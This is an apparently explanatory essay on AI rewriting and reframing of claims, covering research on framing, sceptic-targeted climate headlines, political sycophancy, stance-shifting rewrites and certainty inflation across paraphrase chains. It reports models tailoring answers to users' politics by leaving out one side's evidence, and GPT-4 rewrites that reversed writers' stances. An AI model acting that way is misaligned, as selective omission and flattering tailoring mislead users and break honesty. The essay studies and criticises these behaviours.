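A model also can't infer what a reader knows from the name of a language. A request for "English" could be for readers in London or Chicago. A British pint is about 568 millilitres, while an American one is about 473. If a British leaflet tells a patient to drink three pints of water a day, an American version that changes only the spelling reduces the amount by a sixth. "About seven cups" would be a freer but more accurate translation.

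## Reframing a claim for readers with a different worldview

Nida accepted translating "snow" as "egret feathers" for readers who had never seen snow. People who share a language and a climate can still need different wording because they disagree about what matters. Someone who wants a conservative uncle to read an article about climate change might ask a model for a headline about farming or national security. The new headline may change what he thinks the article is about, even though the article stays the same.

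### Equal facts and chosen facts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, but 78% of the second group chose the gamble.

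Psychologists call this equivalence framing because the two wordings are true in exactly the same situations. In the invented stroke trial, "4 in 100 people on the drug had a stroke" is equivalent to "96 in 100 people on the drug had no stroke". A check based on truth conditions would accept either as a rewrite of the other.

Emphasis framing changes which facts or values are prominent. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) uses communication scholar Robert Entman's account, in which a frame defines a problem, identifies its causes, makes a moral judgment and proposes a remedy. A story about a new wind farm could focus on cheaper electricity or a ruined view. Both may be accurate, but neither implies the other. Most requests to reframe a claim for another worldview call for this kind of framing.

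Equivalent wordings can also convey different information, as Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can sensibly guess that someone has been drinking from it. Likewise, a patient whose doctor mentions the 96 people without a stroke may infer that the doctor thinks well of the drug. On this view, people who respond to the frame are using evidence and needn't be making a mistake.

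That inference can go wrong when a model writes for a particular reader. If the model mentions the 96 only because this patient prefers good news, the framing has nothing to do with the drug, but the patient will probably still take it as a mild recommendation.

### Matching an argument to the reader's values

*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg) describes moral reframing as arguing for something people would normally oppose by appealing to their own moral values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested the idea in 2013 with opinion pieces about the environment. Conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading about pollution contaminating pure air and water than after reading about harm to nature. Voelkel and Feinberg applied the method to the 2016 US presidential election and found that conservatives who read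 a criticism of Donald Trump based on loyalty supported him less than those who read one based on fairness.

These messages differ in their claims as well as their values. Accusing a candidate of unfairness is different from accusing them of disloyalty, so a model that replaces one charge with the other has written a new argument. The new argument may be good, but the original writer might not believe it.

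Moral reframing also depends on knowing what the reader values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared climate messages based on each person's actual top moral value with messages based on an assumed one. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and support for climate policies, whatever the person's politics. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

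*Green and Good?* (2024), an earlier experiment with 715 US adults, found that matching a climate message to people's moral values did not make it more effective, but a mismatch made people judge it less effective. The two studies suggest that guessing a reader's values correctly brings a small benefit at best, while guessing wrong can do harm. A model that knows only that the uncle votes Republican might appeal to purity or patriotism when compassion would have worked better.

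### Climate headlines for sceptics

Sceptics often avoid articles about climate science, so they miss the evidence in them. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) tried to change that by rewriting only the headlines. They gave Llama 3 70B the full text of each article and asked for five headlines that were true to it and "not inconsistent" with the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. The model then picked the headline that conflicted least with those beliefs and judged whether it was misleading. If it was, the process started again.

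The researchers recruited 1,999 US adults and classed as sceptics the 469 who thought global warming was mostly natural or wasn't happening. Everyone saw a simulated social media feed of 20 science headlines, 11 of them for climate articles. Half saw the original climate headlines and half saw Llama's versions. Participants voted each headline up or down, bookmarked at least ten and then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked.

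Sceptics upvoted climate articles 11 percentage points more often with the new headlines. They also bookmarked them 7 points more often, but that increase was not statistically significant. The study mainly tested whether the new headlines affected sceptics differently from people who accept human-caused warming, and they clearly did on both measures. For bookmarks, though, this was partly because the people who accept warming bookmarked climate articles slightly less often with the new headlines.

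The paper's abstract reports that participants who engaged with climate science because of the new headlines moved towards the scientific consensus, but so did those who saw the original headlines. After participants read an article, their average belief rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points on three 100-point scales, and the researchers found no credible evidence that the headline version affected this increase. The design made any such effect hard to detect because everyone read a climate article. Only nine headlines were about other subjects, so anyone who bookmarked ten had to choose at least one about climate. Outside the experiment, a new headline could change beliefs by getting more sceptics to read the article, but the study did not measure whether it would.

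### How the headlines passed a fact-check

Bago and colleagues describe the new headlines as keeping their "factual integrity". They started with 58 articles and dropped 11 because the new headlines did not have the intended effect on a separate group of sceptics. One professional fact-checker then read the other 47 articles and answered three questions about each new headline:

- Is it accurate and free of untrue information?
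- Does it accurately represent the contents of the article?
- How accurate is it, from 0 to 5?

A headline needed two yeses and a score of at least 4 to pass. Nineteen of the 47 headlines failed, although Llama had already classified every one of them as not misleading. An automatic system that relied on Llama's check would have published all 19.

This check was fairly strict, but it compared the new headline with the article, not with the old headline. The paper's examples show what can change between the old and new headlines.

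| Original headline (paraphrased) | Headline for sceptics | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is making turbulence worse for planes, and research on birds could help | "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies" | The worsening and its cause go |
| A look inside the huge "sky rivers" that climate change is swelling | "Chasing the storm: scientists fly into atmospheric rivers to improve forecasts" | The swelling and its cause go; the scientists become the subject |
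| Climate science is reliable, and a satellite timelapse doesn't refute rising seas | "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise" | A rebuttal of sceptics becomes a limit of the evidence |

The bird headline fairly describes an article about birds and turbulence. It leaves out what the sceptic would have disputed, but a reader who opens the article will find that there. The satellite headline is riskier because the original rejects an argument against sea level rise, and a sceptic who reads only the new version could take it as support for that argument. The new headline may well accurately report what the experts told the journalist, so a check for false statements could miss the problem.

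### Softer words and new frames

Many people read only the headline. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, cite an estimate that nobody clicked on 59% of the links shared on Twitter. Their experiments tested whether a model could make liberal headlines more acceptable to conservatives. They used ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US broadcaster, each with the sentence below it. They chose these headlines because conservatives trusted them least.

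In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini was allowed only to replace emotional words with milder synonyms. In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". Both sets of instructions ruled out adding, deleting or reordering facts. Each experiment had 176 conservative participants, and the second also had 172 liberals.

Feroz and Kunst also simulated readers by giving o3-mini each participant's age, sex, race and attitudes and having it rate the same headlines. The table shows how much the rewritten versions changed conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales. The figures for reframing come from the paper's joint analysis of real and simulated readers.

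| | Synonyms: real readers | Synonyms: simulated | Reframing: real readers | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

All four effects of reframing on real readers were statistically significant, but none of the effects of synonyms was. Liberals did not object to the reframed headlines and trusted them slightly more. The simulated readers responded strongly to the synonyms, so a newsroom that tested its headlines only on them would have approved changes that made no significant difference to real readers. The simulated readers also overstated the effect of reframing on perceived bias, and five other OpenAI models made the same mistakes. Reframing worked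 best on people with little trust in the media, but the models predicted it would work best on those who identified most strongly with their political side.

One headline shows what the model had to change to raise trust:

- **Original:** "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate"
- **Synonyms:** "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate"
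- **Reframed:** Trump's recent executive action is "viewed as permitting discrimination"

In the reframed version, the claim that the order permits discrimination becomes the view of unnamed people. The sentence below the headline originally described the White House as making it easier for businesses to discriminate. In the new version, the White House is simplifying hiring regulations, which "could" allow discrimination. This makes the claim less certain and gives the order a respectable purpose. The synonyms also change the meaning, since "criticism" makes an executive order sound like a remark.

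Conservatives who trust the reframed headline more may therefore be trusting a weaker claim. Feroz and Kunst showed the headlines in pairs to other conservatives, who said the facts had changed in 38.1% of their judgments of the reframed versions and 24.0% of their judgments of the synonym versions. Feroz and Kunst conclude that these changes were not the main reason trust increased, because the effects held after they adjusted for how similar in meaning the raters found each pair. But they used one similarity score per article, and participants saw the original or the rewrite of each article at random, so adjusting for the score would hardly alter the average effect even if changes of meaning caused the entire increase in trust. A better test would check whether trust rose as much for pairs rated nearly identical in meaning, though ten headlines are probably too few for that.

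The experiments also measured only trust and openness. They did not test whether anyone changed their mind about the Civil Rights Act, or whether reframing would also make people trust false headlines more.

### When the rewrite changes sides

A rewrite can also adopt a worldview that the writer rejects. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) studied this in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* with 465 people from India and the United States. Some of them wrote comments on hostile online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 rewrote the comments to be "constructive", which the main prompt defined as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. The prompt also gave the writer's country and stance, so the model did not have to guess the writer's side.

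The researchers then labelled the values expressed in each passage, using a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4 produced the first set of labels, and two of the researchers checked and corrected them. The table shows each value's share of the total.

| Value (%) | All comments: original | All comments: GPT-4 | Against same-sex marriage: original | Against same-sex marriage: GPT-4 |
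|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| Security (order and stability) | 18.2 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| Conformity (following rules) | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Benevolence (others' welfare) | 12.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 | 22.7 |
| Universalism (equality and justice) | 29.6 | 42.7 | 16.9 | 44.5 |

The values that shrank are those Schwartz classes as conservative. In comments by people who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam, the researchers found that when the values changed, the stance also became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage should not be legal because marriage is for having children and because it would affect the country's heritage and culture. In GPT-4's version, marriage isn't only for having children, and legalising same-sex marriage wouldn't necessarily affect India's culture. This reads like a reply to the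 comment, but it would appear under the participant's name.

Other participants then compared originals with rewrites, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to their own values. They saw only comments by people from their own country who shared their stance. Americans who supported same-sex marriage chose GPT-4's version 68.4% of the time, while those who opposed it chose the original 56.9% of the time. Opponents still chose the rewrite more than 40% of the time, which is surprising given how often the rewrites reversed the original stance, though they may have been choosing the better-written comment.

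Some of the shift probably came from the instructions to be balanced and promote understanding, which could lead a model to soften a one-sided comment. Heavy AI users' essays about money also tended to be neutral. Still, a rewrite can be respectful and keep the writer's view, as in "I believe marriage should remain between a man and a woman, because raising children is central to it." GPT-4 is also an old model, and the study did not test whether telling it to keep the writer's stance would have worked.

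### Answers that follow the reader's politics

In the studies so far, someone asked for a particular kind of rewrite, but models can also adapt to a reader's politics without being asked. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on 450 short, invented news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts also included a description of the user's political type (such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"), a first-person opinion on the news, or both.

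All 13 models shifted their answers towards the politics they associated with the user's description, even when the user had expressed no opinion. A panel of three models, two of which were among the 13, judged whether each answer gave one side's facts or arguments but left out the other's.

| What the model knew about the user | Answers that left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
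| Political type | 20% |
| Opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

A comment that omits evidence in this way can still be accurate in every sentence. Two neighbours with different politics could ask about the same news and each get an accurate account that covers only half the evidence.

Some models gave the label more weight than the user's own words. When a user described as a "committed conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still shifted their own opinions sharply to the right. Wrong assumptions of this kind backfired in the experiments by Reinero and colleagues. But the models here were giving opinions for a user whose background they had been given, and may have treated the description as a request for tailored comments. The judges' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

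ChatGPT may adapt its answers to a user's politics even when the user doesn't provide a political label. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through its custom instructions or its memory of earlier chats, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers for the user with Republican views mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and answers for the user with Democratic views mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study used only a few accounts and questions, so some of the differences could be random. Still, it suggests that a remark about gun rights could affect how ChatGPT later explains a climate report. In work that did not focus on politics, reader profiles also made health summaries less faithful.

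Without information about the reader, models seem to change a text's political slant less often. Raman and colleagues had five models write headlines for news reports about Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The models significantly strengthened the original headline's political slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. All the articles covered one event, so other stories could produce different rates. A stable slant doesn't guarantee an accurate headline, as 18.5% of the models' headlines did not indicate that the claim was false.

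### Persuasion is a different task

A rewrite succeeds if it conveys the source's claim, but a stronger or simpler claim may persuade the reader more effectively. "Rewrite this so that my uncle understands it" and "rewrite this so that my uncle agrees" are therefore different requests, although many people would use them interchangeably.

Making a claim more persuasive can conflict with keeping it accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive, including extra training and instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence, also tended to make their claims less accurate. The size of the effect may differ when models rewrite a source, since the experiments tested conversations.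 But rewarding a model for changing minds creates the same incentive to inflate findings when it rewrites.

Tailoring a message to the reader may not achieve much. Feroz and Kunst cite another study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring AI-written political messages to individuals added less than one percentage point to their effect, so a plain and accurate version would persuade most readers nearly as well as a personalised one.

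### Respect or manipulation?

Supporters of reframing can point out that the original text was not neutral. Bago and colleagues argue that climate journalists increasingly write for people who already accept the science, which drives sceptics away. If a headline assumes concern about the climate, leaving it unchanged favours readers who are already concerned. Reframing can also give people reasons they would accept on reflection. A farmer who doesn't care about polar bears may care about drought, and telling the farmer what a climate report found about drought takes that concern seriously. Teachers and doctors adapt explanations to their listeners, and few people consider this dishonest.

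Reframing could be called manipulation because the farmer can't see that a neighbour got a different version, or that someone chose drought because it would work on farmers. When everyone reads the same article, a critic can challenge its emphasis in public, but if a model writes a private version for every reader, nobody can easily check what each person was told. The writer may also be appealing to a value they don't hold. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 US liberals whether they would use a conservative moral appeal to win conservatives over to environmental protection. Those in favour mainly thought it would work, while those against worried about their integrity.

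Both sides could probably accept the drought example if the report does cover drought and the writer is open about the choice. The bird headline is harder to defend because it attracts sceptics partly by hiding that the article is about climate change, which they would have wanted to know before choosing it. In two of four analyses by Bago and colleagues, sceptics were more likely to regret bookmarking an article if they had seen the new headline. The researchers suggest that these headlines may have led sceptics to more negative or alarming articles than they would otherwise have chosen. Their regret seems to be more about being misled than about objecting to climate science.

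### What the developers' documents allow

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, state that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model can adapt its tone, but it should not change its position just to agree with the user. The Model Spec also prohibits the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, and lists selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints among the ways it could do so.

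Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives Claude more room to choose what to emphasize and how to frame it compassionately, for example when talking to someone who is grieving. But it treats deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements as deception, much like a lie.

Under both documents, two readers who ask about the same study should get the same facts. The position is less clear when a user asks for a rewrite that someone else will read. In that case the agenda is the user's, not the model's, and Anthropic's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, which don't include persuasive writing that a user requests. Whether Claude should help then depends mainly on the harm the text could do. Claude could therefore write a one-sided headline for a user's sceptical uncle without breaking the honesty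 rules, and the uncle would not know that the user had asked for one side.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that models don't always meet these standards even when they answer the user directly. Two of the 13 models, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b, were OpenAI's, and none was Anthropic's.

### One claim for two readers

Here is another invented finding:

> Forty towns cut their speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Over two years, road injuries fell by 12% more there than in 40 similar towns that kept the old limit. The lower limit may have prevented injuries. Car journeys took 4% longer on average.

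Suppose one reader cares most about protecting vulnerable people and another about personal freedom. A model could reframe a claim carefully or carelessly for each reader.

| Reader | Version (invented) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protection, careful | "A lower speed limit may have spared people from injury. Over two years, injuries fell by 12% more in 40 towns that adopted it than in similar towns. Car journeys took 4% longer." | Emphasis; the exact limits go |
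| Protection, careless | "Slower traffic keeps children safe" | Certainty rises; children appear; the numbers and the longer journeys go |
| Freedom, careful | "Being free to travel includes arriving unhurt. Over two years, injuries fell by 12% more in 40 towns with a lower speed limit than in similar towns, possibly because of the limit. Car journeys took 4% longer." | A value judgment appears; the exact limits go |
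| Freedom, careless | "Towns that set their own speed limits had fewer injuries" | Local choice appears as the likely cause; the lower limit, the numbers and the longer journeys go |

The careless version for the second reader is the most harmful. The source has no information about who set the limits, and "set their own speed limits" could equally describe a town that raised them. A reader who values freedom might use the finding to argue for higher speed limits.

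The careful version for the same reader also adds something, the sentence about arriving unhurt. A check for unsupported additions would correctly flag it, since the study doesn't address freedom. But readers can see that it is an opinion and reject it without misunderstanding the result. It would be a bigger problem if the model added it to a text that someone else had signed.

Omissions are harder to judge. If the model dropped the 4% increase in journey times from the first reader's careful version, every remaining sentence would still follow from the source, and that reader might not care much about journey times anyway. But she could then vote for a lower limit without knowing that it would make journeys longer, and she would be unprepared when the other reader brought this up. With both careful versions, the two readers would have the same 12% and 4% figures and could argue about whether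 the safer roads were worth the extra time.

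## What happens when a rewrite is rewritten

A research finding usually goes through several rewrites before it reaches the public. A press officer turns the paper into a press release, a journalist writes a story from the release, and a chatbot may then use the story to answer a reader's question. The invented stroke trial could change like this:

| Step | Text (invented) | What is lost or added |
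|---|---|---|
| Paper | "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in this age group," with the counts and the interval | |
| Press release | "Drug may cut strokes by a third in over-60s, trial finds" | The counts, the interval and the upper age limit go |
| News story | "New drug cuts strokes by a third, study finds" | "May" and the age group go |
| Chatbot | "Yes, this drug reduces your risk of stroke by about a third" | The study goes; "your" appears |

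Each version is fairly close to the one before it, but the chatbot's answer is a firm promise, even though the trial it is based on could not rule out the possibility that there was no effect.

A later rewriter can't repair this using only the previous version. Suppose a trial ten times as large had found 200 strokes among 5,000 people on the drug and 300 among 5,000 on placebo. The risk ratio would again be 0.67, but the interval would run from 0.56 to 0.79, which is good evidence that the drug works. Both trials could produce the same headline, so someone with only the headline can't know whether "may" belongs in it. Adding "may" to every health story would understate the larger trial's evidence. A chatbot that searches the web can open the paper, but then it is rewriting the paper, not the news story.

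*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in arithmetic. Models kept a running total of purchases over as many as eight steps, with only a short note passed from each step to the next. The researchers planted a $7 error in the first subtotal. Some notes included the total but omitted the purchases, so later steps could not check the total. Chains without the planted error had no wrong answers at any length, so the researchers attribute the spread of errors to the missing purchases rather than the repetition.

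### From paper to press release to news

People were exaggerating scientific findings in press releases and news stories long before chatbots began rewriting them. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. It counted a text as exaggerated if, compared with the paper, it gave more direct advice, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or went further in applying a study of animals, cells or simulations to people.

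| | Advice | Causal claims | Claims about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases with exaggeration | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories with exaggeration, if the press release had it | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories with exaggeration, if the press release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |

On these figures, between 71% and 86% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release, depending on the type of claim. Journalists therefore don't deserve all the blame, and neither do press officers, since scientists usually approve the releases. The papers themselves may also be exaggerated, which this method would not detect.

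The association doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a paper that is easy to overstate could lead both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, about one in five news stories did not. Those journalists may have read the paper, spoken to a scientist, or just chosen a weaker verb.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost the same, with exaggeration in 82% of stories when the release had it and 16% when it did not. For advice, the association disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was because their definition of exaggerated advice included sensible additions, such as a press officer's warning not to eat too much chocolate when a study had linked it to a lower risk of disease.

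Journalists can also add certainty themselves. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* covers medical news on the website of a German journal for physicians. Of 100 headlines with a matching press release, 78 stated a cause without qualification, but only 32 of the press releases matching those 78 headlines did. Other journalists may do the opposite. Poynter, a US journalism organisation, reports on a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles and papers, which showed that journalists often understated findings, perhaps out of caution.

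### Do caveats cost coverage?

The evidence mostly suggests that press officers don't need to exaggerate to get research covered. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims received news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added 534 press releases from journals and looked at caveats. Press releases with a caveat about a causal claim received coverage 63% of the time, compared with 47% for those without one. Caveats about advice made no clear difference.

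The randomised trial in *Claims of causality in health news* tested this more directly. Researchers suggested more cautious claims, explicit statements about causality, or both, for some of 312 press releases. Coverage was 55% with or without the suggestions about claims. It was 53% with the suggested statements about causality and 56% without them. But the trial was a weak test, because press offices could reject the suggestions and many releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. Bratton and colleagues, however, cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to receive coverage.

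News stories often drop a press release's caveats, and they rarely include a caveat when the press release has none. In the 2016 study, 46% of stories had a caveat about a causal claim when the press release did, compared with 10% when it did not. The trial measured something more specific, a statement about whether the study design could show cause and effect. That statement appeared in 20% of stories when the press release included one and in under 1% when it did not.

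### Five paraphrases in a row

After a paper is published, a language model could write every later version of it. To see how certainty would change, Belem and colleagues had each of their five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times. Their judge compared every version with the original sentence.

When models rewrote scientific findings repeatedly, most of the change happened on the first pass, and the rates then levelled off. But they kept raising the certainty of X-ray sentences on later passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. The share that became less certain hardly changed and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

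In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The last paraphrase started from "may", a seemingly harmless change from "could", and removed the doubt.

A simple model helps to interpret the rise from 20% to 40%. Suppose that each pass inflates a share *p* of the sentences that earlier passes left alone, and that inflated sentences stay inflated. After *n* passes, the inflated share is

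1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, well above the 40% the team observed. Going from 20% after the first pass to 40% after the fifth requires each later pass to inflate only about 7% of the remaining sentences.

The gap probably arises because some sentences are much easier to inflate than others. Inflated X-ray sentences rarely returned to their original certainty, so such reversals probably don't explain it. Half of the X-ray sentences already sounded certain, so suppose that the models could inflate only the other half. A first-pass rate of 20% overall would then mean 40% of that half. At that rate, five passes would inflate 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%, of all the sentences, which is much closer to the observed figure. Real sentences don't divide this neatly, since models sometimes strengthen a claim that already sounds certain. But a sentence that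 keeps its hedge through the first pass is probably harder to inflate than average.

The simple model is even less accurate for scientific findings. On average, the five AI models raised certainty in 26.7% of their first paraphrases, so the simple model predicts 79% after five passes, but the actual rates levelled off after the first pass. Belem and colleagues suggest that the results for X-ray sentences may differ partly because those sentences had about three times as many hedging words for their length (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54), which gave later passes more to weaken.

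The rate of inflated sentences can also stay level while the sentences keep changing, because a sentence counts as inflated whether it is slightly or much more certain than the original. By the fifth pass, the judge's scores had moved towards greater certainty for scientific findings too.

### Why repeated rewrites settle down

The levelling off may also happen because later paraphrases largely repeat earlier ones. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row, the results settled into a small set of recurring versions, and switching between models or prompts disrupted this only slightly. If the fifth paraphrase is nearly the same as the third, the model has little new opportunity to drop a hedge.

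Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this tendency in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, where models passed texts along a chain as children pass a whispered message. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran 50-step chains with six models. Depending on the chain, the model's task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Software measured each version's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

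The team calls a value that texts move towards, wherever they start, an attractor. To find one, they fit a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = a + s × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings every text closer to the attractor, *a* ÷ (1 − *s*). The closer *s* is to 0, the faster this happens. For example, if difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with *a* = 6 and *s* = 0.5, the attractor is 12. A text that needs 8 years of schooling would need 10 after the first run and 11 after the second, while one that needs 16 would need 14 and then 13.

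Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a line with a slope of 0.95 would count, and it would pull texts together very slowly. The differences in strength are more informative. The pull was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued one, so instructions to keep the meaning seem to limit drift. Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini made them longer.

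Testing a single rewrite can therefore give a poor idea of what a chain of rewrites will produce. When the models wrote new texts inspired by the old ones, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. None of the four measures shows whether a claim has survived, because two texts can converge on the same length and politeness while making opposite claims.

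### A hundred translations

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured whether facts survived repeated translation. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the result of the last. Survey researchers use a single round to check a translation. The texts were 150 book summaries, 150 film script passages and 150 news articles, each 100 to 200 words long.

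With Thai as the other language, Llama 3.1 8B changed a news report like this:

| Round | What the text reported |
|---|---|
| Original | A lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | Much the same, but with one slab and a car worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell from it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it |
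| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it |

By round 10, the figure for the car's value had become the amount of the fine. By round 50, the text described the vehicle that had caused the accident as its victim. A translator who saw only that version would have no reason to suspect that the story had once involved a fine.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored factuality by splitting each version into small claims and checking them against the original text. On the news articles, scores fell slowest with French and fastest with Thai, for both Llama and the weaker Mistral 7B. Mohamed and colleagues point to each language's similarity to English and the amount of it in the training data. They also say that facts survived better with languages in Latin script, but script can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral lost facts slightly faster with Vietnamese, which uses a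 Latin alphabet, than with Chinese.

Factuality fell the most in longer chains. When each round went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, the factuality score was 0.063 after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German reduced it to 0.054. Both kinds of chain reached 0.04 by round 100, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. The scores then levelled off only because they were already close to zero.

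When Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving their full meaning, factuality fell more steadily than in the translation chains and was still falling after the last rewrite. Making word choice less random slowed the loss of facts in a separate translation test, but it increased certainty distortion in the experiments by Belem and colleagues.

These models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Current systems are much more capable and would probably lose facts more slowly. News stories also rarely go through 100 rewrites, but much shorter chains can fail too. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of messages passed between AI agents, cites work on delegated tasks in which accuracy collapsed within five stages.

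## How changes of meaning are detected

Anyone who compares "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in this age group" with the rewrite "The drug lowers the risk of stroke in this age group" can see that the rewrite is firmer. A hospital that rewrites thousands of reports can't easily pay people to compare every pair, so researchers have developed automatic checks, though several of them would miss the removal of "may".

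| Method | What it compares | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words in the rewrite and in the source or a human-written version | Share of words that match |
| Embedding similarity | Lists of numbers that a model calculates from each text | Similarity score |
| Entailment | Source and rewrite, in one or both directions | How likely one is to follow from the other |
| Question answering | Answers that the two texts give to the same questions | How closely the answers match |
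| Claim checking | Each claim in the rewrite and the source | Share of claims supported |
| LLM judge | Whatever texts the prompt contains | A verdict, often with a reason |
| Expert review | Source and rewrite | Ratings or a list of errors |

### Word overlap

The source sentence in the stroke example has 12 words. The firmer version has 11, and 10 of them (91%) come from the source. A faithful rewrite might be "People aged 60 to 75 might have fewer strokes if they take this medicine." It shares only the word "this" with the source, so a measure based on word overlap would score the version with the error much higher.

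Comparing a rewrite with human-written versions helps only if one of them uses similar words. In the PLABA competition, Ondov and colleagues had four human versions of every sentence, but word-overlap scores still correlated poorly with experts' judgments of accuracy and simplicity. SARI, the main score at SimpleText, was among the worst.

### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similar meanings. As *MeaningBERT*, a paper on measuring whether sentences keep their meaning, explains, a model first turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The program then matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other. Averaging these best matches over the reference text gives recall, and averaging them over the rewrite gives precision. The final score, F1, combines the two:

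F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This method scores "medicine" as a good match for "drug", but it gives a hedge little weight. If "may" matched nothing and scored 0 in the stroke example, while every other word matched perfectly, recall would be 11/12, precision 1 and F1 about 0.96. A real program would give a somewhat different figure, but "may" would still be only one word in twelve.

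Similarity scores between whole texts can also miss changes of meaning. Belem and colleagues had two models edit scientific findings to make them more or less certain while changing as little else as possible. The edits typically involved two to four words, and the median similarity between the original and edited sentences was close to the maximum of 1.

Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore for their rewritten clinical documents. For patient versions written under the basic instructions, it was about 82 out of 100 for all three models, although the models had kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 39% of the terms that remained. The score was higher, at 86.5, for the summaries that preserved certainty best, at 63%. But a user who saw only the two scores couldn't tell how much better certainty had been preserved, and the higher score may just reflect wording closer to the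 source.

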